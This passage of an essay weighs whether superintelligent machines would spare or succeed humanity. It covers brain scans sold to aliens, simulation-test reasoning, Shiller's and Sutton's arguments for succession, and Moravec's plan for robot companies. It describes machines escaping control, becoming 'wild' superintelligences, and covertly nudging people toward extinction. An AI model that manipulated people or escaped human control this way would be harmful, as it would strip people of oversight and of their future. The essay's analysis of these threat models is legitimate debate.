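A machine civilisation probably would not need the forests to cool the Earth either. The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock* notes that the machines would probably use other kinds of geoengineering as well as preserving organic life. A sunshade that blocked 1% of the Earth's sunlight would need an area of about 1.3 million square kilometres, which is enormous by our standards but tiny for machines that can surround the Sun with panels. A review of *Novacene* in UnHerd asks what would stop such powerful machines from removing the atmosphere,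 or from turning the whole Earth into memory banks and processors. The machines could also move to places such as asteroids, where they would have no reason to care whether the Earth's oceans boiled.

Lovelock himself says the machines will need organic life "initially at least", and he hopes people can enjoy a peaceful retirement during the first stage of the change. He also thinks the Earth, which now averages about 15°C, is very unlikely to get close to 47°C in the imaginable future. So the machines would need living things most in a distant emergency, and by then they would have had ages to develop something better. At most, his argument gives humans some protection while machines still live on the Earth and cannot control its climate. Even then, he expects them to think of us as we think of plants, and perhaps to display us as Kew Gardens displays its collection.

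### Selling human records to distant civilisations

People might be worth something to a machine that had no use for them, because it might one day meet aliens who would pay for them. Yudkowsky and Soares both mention the possibility that it would scan people's brains before killing them and later sell the scans to aliens, who might bring the people back to life in a computer. This depends on there being aliens to meet, and Lovelock believed that humans and their successors were alone in the universe.

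The machine would not have to care about humans to keep their files, and storing them would take very little matter. By Moravec's estimates of 10^18 bits per person and a hundred atoms per bit, the records of all eight billion people would fit into about 16 tonnes of carbon. If a buyer might offer the resources of a single star for the files, even a tiny chance of a sale would justify keeping them.

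The chance that machines would spare humans because of aliens could still be tiny. There must be aliens within reach who have something the machine wants, and at least one of them must want humans in particular. Soares expects evolved species to have more in common with each other than with machines like ours, so some aliens might well feel sorry for us. One generous buyer would be enough, so the chance is higher if there are many civilisations. But Soares also stresses that even generous aliens would have countless other uses for their resources. Greenblatt's sceptical reader adds that they would have to care about humans specifically, so that creating a trillion other happy beings would not make up for losing them. This reader still put the chance at 5–10%, compared with 1% for machines sparing humans out of concern acquired in training.

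A sale of this kind gives the machine a reason to keep a stored record of people, but not a living population. It would keep people alive only if it expected buyers to pay enough extra for living people to cover their upkeep, perhaps for the billions of years before it met a buyer. If it sold the files instead, the buyers would decide what happened to the people in them, and might give them a small world of their own or put them in a zoo.

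A machine might also spare people because, as several commenters on Yudkowsky's essay suggest, it could be inside a simulation whose makers want to see how it treats its creators. Suppose it gives this a one-in-a-million chance and thinks the makers would reward it for sparing people with as much as it could otherwise own. The expected reward is then a millionth of what it could otherwise own, far more than it would lose by sparing the Earth. But the machine would also have to consider testers who reward the opposite, such as ones who want to see whether it wastes resources on creatures it has no use for. It would spare people for this reason only if it thought that the kinder testers were more likely or would reward it more.

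## Whether people would choose to be succeeded by machines

People might decide the matter before any machine does, by choosing machines as their successors. Succession means that the leading role in civilisation passes from humans to machines. It need not involve killing or human extinction, though some people would welcome it even if humans died out.

### How humans could dwindle peacefully

One route is for people to copy their minds into computers. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that by 2099 people who run as software would greatly outnumber those who still think with biological neurons.

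Moravec describes how a person could become a machine without deciding to stop being biological. An ageing person spends more and more time operating a distant robot body, because it is stronger than their own and has better senses. Later they connect their nerves directly to the equipment and do without most of their old body. When the brain begins to fail too, electronic parts gradually replace it. Each step is a sensible treatment for a patient who would otherwise get worse, but after the last one nothing biological remains.

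Philosophers disagree about whether the patient would survive this. Either way, a city of such people would be a running digital copy of humanity, not a living population. At a workshop on his essay, Moravec imagined that machines might offer humans a better, simulated world in exchange for the Earth, human bodies included.

Other people hope to merge with machines. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), Scott Alexander argues that this won't happen by default. He says surgeons could already implant swords and guns in people's arms, but doing so would be a terrible idea. A calculator in the brain is not much better than one in the hand, and a full merger would rewire so much of the brain that it might no longer be yours. Alexander also expects machines to outperform human-machine combinations before such surgery is possible. This is a good argument against healthy people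 merging to gain an advantage, but it applies less to Moravec's patient, who accepts each implant because something is failing.

Humans could also have fewer children. Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) suggests a "gradual petering out" in which each generation is much smaller than the last. If women had about 1.4 children each, each generation would be roughly two thirds the size of the one before, and eight billion people would become about 140 million in 300 years. The last person would be born in about 1,700 years.

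Alexander mentions that people might come to prefer robots to human partners. Some might also stop having children on principle. The Irish Times article *Elon Musk sees humanity’s purpose as a facilitator of superintelligent AI* (2025) quotes a man who had lunch in Palo Alto with young AI scientists. They told him that having a "bio baby" was unethical because it would commit them to the baby instead of to the AI of the future.

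But some communities can keep growing even when the average birth rate is low. If one person in a thousand belonged to a group that doubled every generation, and nothing stopped its growth, the group would go from eight million people to about eight billion in ten generations. Copying, merging and low birth rates could all make biological humans a small minority, but biological humans would die out only if every lasting community took part, or if those who refused could no longer support themselves.

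### Why some people would welcome it

Moravec calls intelligent machines our "mind children". In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he describes them as "ourselves in more potent form" and says we should give them every advantage, then bow out when we can no longer contribute.

Part of his reason is that machines would be better at acquiring and keeping knowledge. Our genes usually survive in our relatives, but much of what we have learned dies with us. Machines could pass a culture on directly. He told the journalist Charles Platt in *Superhumanism* that the human form "clearly isn't designed to be a scientist", because people need years of unnatural training and their brains start to deteriorate just as they begin to figure things out. People are also poorly equipped for space, where machines have already gone farther and seen more.

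Machines could almost certainly explore further than we can, but whether they would depends on their goals. A successor that wanted only titanium cubes would do a poor job of continuing human science. Moravec's point also supports sending machines to the stars more than it supports letting them replace us, because they could explore without humans dying out.

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks succession is coming whether we like it or not. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he argues for this in four steps:

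1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He concludes that AIs or augmented humans will inevitably succeed us, and he encourages people to be proud of it. In his view, the universe has gone from dust to stars to planets to life, and is now entering an age of design. Living things can copy themselves without understanding how they work. Parents, for example, produce intelligent children without knowing what intelligence is. Designed minds will understand themselves, so they will be able to change much faster. He says we can choose whether to regard them as our offspring.

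Patel accepted all four steps but was not reassured. He said kinship isn't enough, since the Nazis were human and we would still worry about handing power to a generation of them. He said unhappiness with the present isn't enough either, since a Russian who disliked the tsar should have asked what kind of change the Bolsheviks offered before joining them. Sutton replied that most people already have little influence over the world, that the current situation is "pretty bad", and that we should avoid feeling entitled to control the future because we were here first.

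The fourth step is the least secure. Intelligence doesn't automatically lead to power, since the cleverest people rarely run countries, although an intelligence gap as wide as the one between humans and chimpanzees probably would. Even if succession is inevitable, that doesn't make it good. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts an essay accusing people with such views of believing that might makes right. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes Sutton saying "we should not resist" succession.

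In other talks, Sutton has put more weight on how humans and machines would live together. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he questions the assumption that AI systems must always share our goals. He told a conference in Shanghai that humans and AIs could both flourish through "decentralized cooperation", according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). But cooperation protects the weaker side only while that side has something to offer. Sutton also told Patel that change should be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with succession being inevitable, because people who object to it would then have no choice.

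### Shiller's moral argument

Shiller assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble ours in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, and that these minds need not suffer from ageing, cruelty or unreasonable desires. He also thinks the resources that keep humans alive could support more and better artificial lives. His argument does not require succession to be inevitable.

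Suppose a human life uses 100 watts and contains 50 units of well-being, while an artificial life uses 10 watts and contains 80. The power that supports one human could instead support ten artificial people, with 800 units of well-being in total.

To get from there to replacement, Shiller relies on the moral principle that if we can make future generations much better off while giving up comparatively little, we should, even if this changes who those generations are. He defends it by comparing it to a more familiar principle. Suppose a country enriches itself by warming the climate. The policy affects who meets whom, and therefore which children are born. People living in the hotter world can't complain that they would have been better off without the policy, because they would not have existed. Most of us still think the policy is wrong. Shiller infers that we should care how well future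 people live, whoever they turn out to be. He finds it hard to see why we would then be obliged not to make the future worse but have no reason to make it better.

He concludes that once such minds are possible, the decent thing for humanity to do is to engineer its own extinction. He rules out force and suicide, would let anyone who wanted natural children have them, and doesn't claim that humanity would be wrong to refuse. The last humans would have their artificial descendants for company.

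Shiller answers several objections. If struggle makes life better, we could design creatures that struggle just the right amount. Medicine might cure human defects, but he expects starting again to be easier, and human bodies would still need farmland. If humans make the world more diverse, artificial creatures could make it even more diverse, and a few small human communities would be enough to preserve the species.

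He admits that readers who reject the conclusion can treat the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. The assumption about resources looks weaker once machines can leave the Earth. Greenblatt estimates that preserving the whole planet would take less than a billionth of what a machine civilisation could own, so replacing humans would improve such a future by only a tiny proportion. A strict utilitarian would still want the extra billions of good lives, but somebody who thinks a future can be good enough would not.

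People can also want artificial descendants for reasons that don't require humans to disappear. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, the philosopher John Danaher argues that such offspring could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after we died. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Matthew Barnett expects AIs trained on human data to share our moral concepts, and he would give them some control of the future, as he would human children.

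### What existing people could say against it

Elon Musk says that at his 44th birthday party in 2015, the Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Musk answered that he was indeed pro-human. In his interview for Tablet magazine's podcast, he said this disagreement prompted him to create OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. OpenAI is now one of the companies trying to build machines that could succeed humans.

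Shiller also argues that favouring one's own species is a prejudice like racism. Alexander answers this charge with a story about an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams. He bets that even Page would support the humans. He adds that nobody would call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out, and that people's rights to life, liberty and property do not lapse when somebody superior arrives. Alexander would be most willing to accept AI successors that did not want to replace us by force.

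Since Shiller also rejects force, he could agree with all of this. A better reply to him comes from *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, which imagines a designed forest where trees have natural handholds, mushrooms glow at night, and no insects bite. The essay welcomes such a forest, but not as a replacement for the forests we have. Likewise, few parents would exchange their daughter for a happier girl. We can value particular things that already exist as well as the total amount of good in the world. Shiller would call this a bias, and much of the dispute is about whether he is right.

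The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* whether we would be willing to fill the universe with a society of lizards and let humanity gradually die out, if that turned out to be the right thing to do. The question is difficult for anyone who would leave the decision to morality. Someone who says no thinks there are sacrifices that morality can't demand of us, or that we may refuse to make even if it does.

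### Whether people have agreed

If succession has to be voluntary, it matters how many people would accept it. No pollster seems to have asked them directly. The closest question comes from a national poll of 3,008 registered US voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026, which Lakshya Jain (2026) discusses in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. Of those polled, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% placed AI among their two most important issues. The 25% in the title are voters who thought extinction could happen and did not rank AI as an important issue. They may still not accept extinction, because a voter can dread it and rank food prices higher.

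The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* suggests that most people are wary of advanced AI. Two thirds of US adults in its survey thought that, without proper safeguards, it was likely to cause "significant harm to humanity". But that question doesn't show what people would think of benign successors.

Evidence about AI researchers is even thinner. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. They found that the guests disagreed mainly about forecasts and what causes what. For example, Yann LeCun thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated and Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently, but both treat human extinction as unacceptable. But podcast guests aren't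 a representative sample of AI researchers, and speakers left more than 40% of their value judgements unstated, so the models had to infer them.

People who accept succession are probably a small minority, but some of them work on the technology. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025 about creating a "Worthy Successor". Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. When a former congressman said that AI should remain a tool, the organiser, Dan Faggella, told him he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed. A researcher from a major AI company told the reporter that he could accept human extinction, because AIs learn from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them.

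Even if a large majority agreed to be succeeded by machines, they could agree only for themselves. People who wanted to keep having human children would still have a claim to do so.

### Exploration without experience

Faggella compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He thinks that if AI could carry the flame further and produce kinds of bliss and value we can't imagine, we should perhaps let it. His argument depends on machines being conscious.

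People might not choose to be succeeded by machines. Alexander says that if we are lucky, anything clever enough to outcompete us will be at least as conscious as we are, but consciousness may belong to only a few kinds of information processing, and the most useful kinds may not be among them. He also wants successors to be distinct individuals, and he worries that they might lack art, because a machine with almost any goal will study physics, but music may be an accident of how human brains developed.

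A machine doesn't need to be conscious to explore. A formal knowledge-seeking agent's information gain depends only on how its probabilities change, so it could map a billion galaxies without anyone being aware of them. If discovery is valuable because someone understands and enjoys it, mapping them this way would have no value.

Uncertainty about whether the machines would be conscious is a reason to wait. Suppose a future led by conscious machines is worth 10, one led by unconscious machines is worth 0, and one led by humans is worth 1. If there is a 30% chance that the machines are conscious, immediate succession is worth 3 on average, more than keeping humans in charge. But if people first found out whether the machines were conscious, they could choose machines if they were and humans otherwise. That would be worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7 on average. By Ord's figures, a thousand years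 of research would put only about one in five million of the reachable galaxies out of range.

So even an enthusiast should prefer to wait, as long as research can answer the question and nobody else goes ahead in the meantime. Both conditions are doubtful, the first because a machine that had learned from human writing might describe rich experiences whether or not it had any.

### Whether serving humans would hold machines back

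One might favour succession because machines that had to look after humans would learn less. Conitzer's thought experiment helps to test this. He imagines humans who are devoted to ants, and writes short memoirs for them under different rules. (He argues neither for nor against freedom for AI. His aim is to show how hard it would be to give a superintelligence sensible instructions.)

In the first memoir, the humans perform only tasks that ants can understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters. They never develop science, so they don't know what to do when a disease kills the ants. In another, the humans are allowed to study the world in their free time but not to use what they learn to help the ants in new ways. They identify a deadly fungus but don't stop it from spreading, and they have more time for research as the number of colonies falls. Other humans are allowed to pass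 on information but not intervene, or to take only actions that ants would recognise, such as leading an infected ant away from its colony, which rules out developing an antifungal.

Other humans have very different rules and may do anything that leaves the anthills as they are. They cover Mars with laboratories and keep expanding through the galaxy and beyond, all to protect the ants, which don't know what a planet is, from new diseases, meteorites and the ageing Sun.

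A duty to weaker creators therefore limits knowledge most when it restricts the stronger mind to methods its creators understand. Those restrictions also hurt the creators, since the ants die of diseases the humans could have cured. A duty that sets only the goal can be a powerful reason to explore. But the humans would then seek knowledge only to help the ants, so they would have no reason to study a distant galaxy that could never affect an ant. To study it anyway, they would need curiosity of their own and permission to act on it.

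Understanding the creators could become a huge research project. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some ants would probably like to travel at nearly the speed of light, and engineers build the spaceships.

### Machines in space and humans on Earth

If machines could explore while humans kept the Earth, nobody would have to choose between the two. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) describes how this might work. Robot companies do all the work, and their taxes support every human, like a pension. Only humans can vote. Laws built into the companies' goals protect human rights and limit the companies' size, and "police" clauses make the companies act together against any that go wrong.

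Under Moravec's proposal, people may improve their bodies within broad human limits. Anyone who wants to go further must give up their vote, their income and their home on Earth. In return they get complete freedom in space and enough money to settle there. Moravec suggests that voters might let them leave behind a copy of themselves, altered to prefer staying.

The arrangement suits both sides, since the machines would give up very little by leaving the Earth alone. Its weakness is that the laws bind the machines on Earth, while most of the growth happens in space. If the machines in space doubled in number every year and the police on Earth did not grow, there would be about a million times as many machines in space after 20 years. Moravec described a similar danger in a prediction collected by Elon University, in which a company goes bankrupt and abandons its research robots in space.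 The robots become "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife" and turn everything around them into machines. He suggests extending the police clauses into a planetary defence, but in his later synopsis he expects "tame" superintelligences to protect us only for a while and says the future belongs to the wild ones.

The arrangement would last only if the machines that leave carried the rule protecting the Earth with them. Before they left, their builders could make the rule one of the machines' final goals, and the machines could check every copy for errors. It would also help if many independent groups of machines wanted the rule kept and would act against any group that broke it.

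Even a small risk of failure adds up. With a 0.1% chance of collapsing each year, the arrangement would have an even chance of lasting about 690 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the yearly risk would have to be below one in 1.4 million. No human treaty has come close to being that reliable, so the Earth's safety would have to depend mostly on what the machines wanted.

Some philosophers would object to the arrangement even if it lasted. *Why We Shouldn't Want to Be the Pets of Super-intelligent Machines* (Richard Meckien, 2024) summarises a talk in which Sparrow argues that even friendly superintelligence would be disastrous. He draws on Philip Pettit's "neo-republican" philosophy, in which a person is free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will, so a slave is not free even if the master is kind. By that standard, people on Moravec's Earth would not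 be free, however well they lived, because the machines could change the terms whenever they liked.

Machines might be able to change the terms covertly. Moravec expects robot companies competing for customers to build detailed models of human psychology and steer people with subtle nudges, "like adults redirecting toddlers". Machines that could do this might also persuade people to have fewer children or move into a simulation, and everyone would appear to have chosen this freely.
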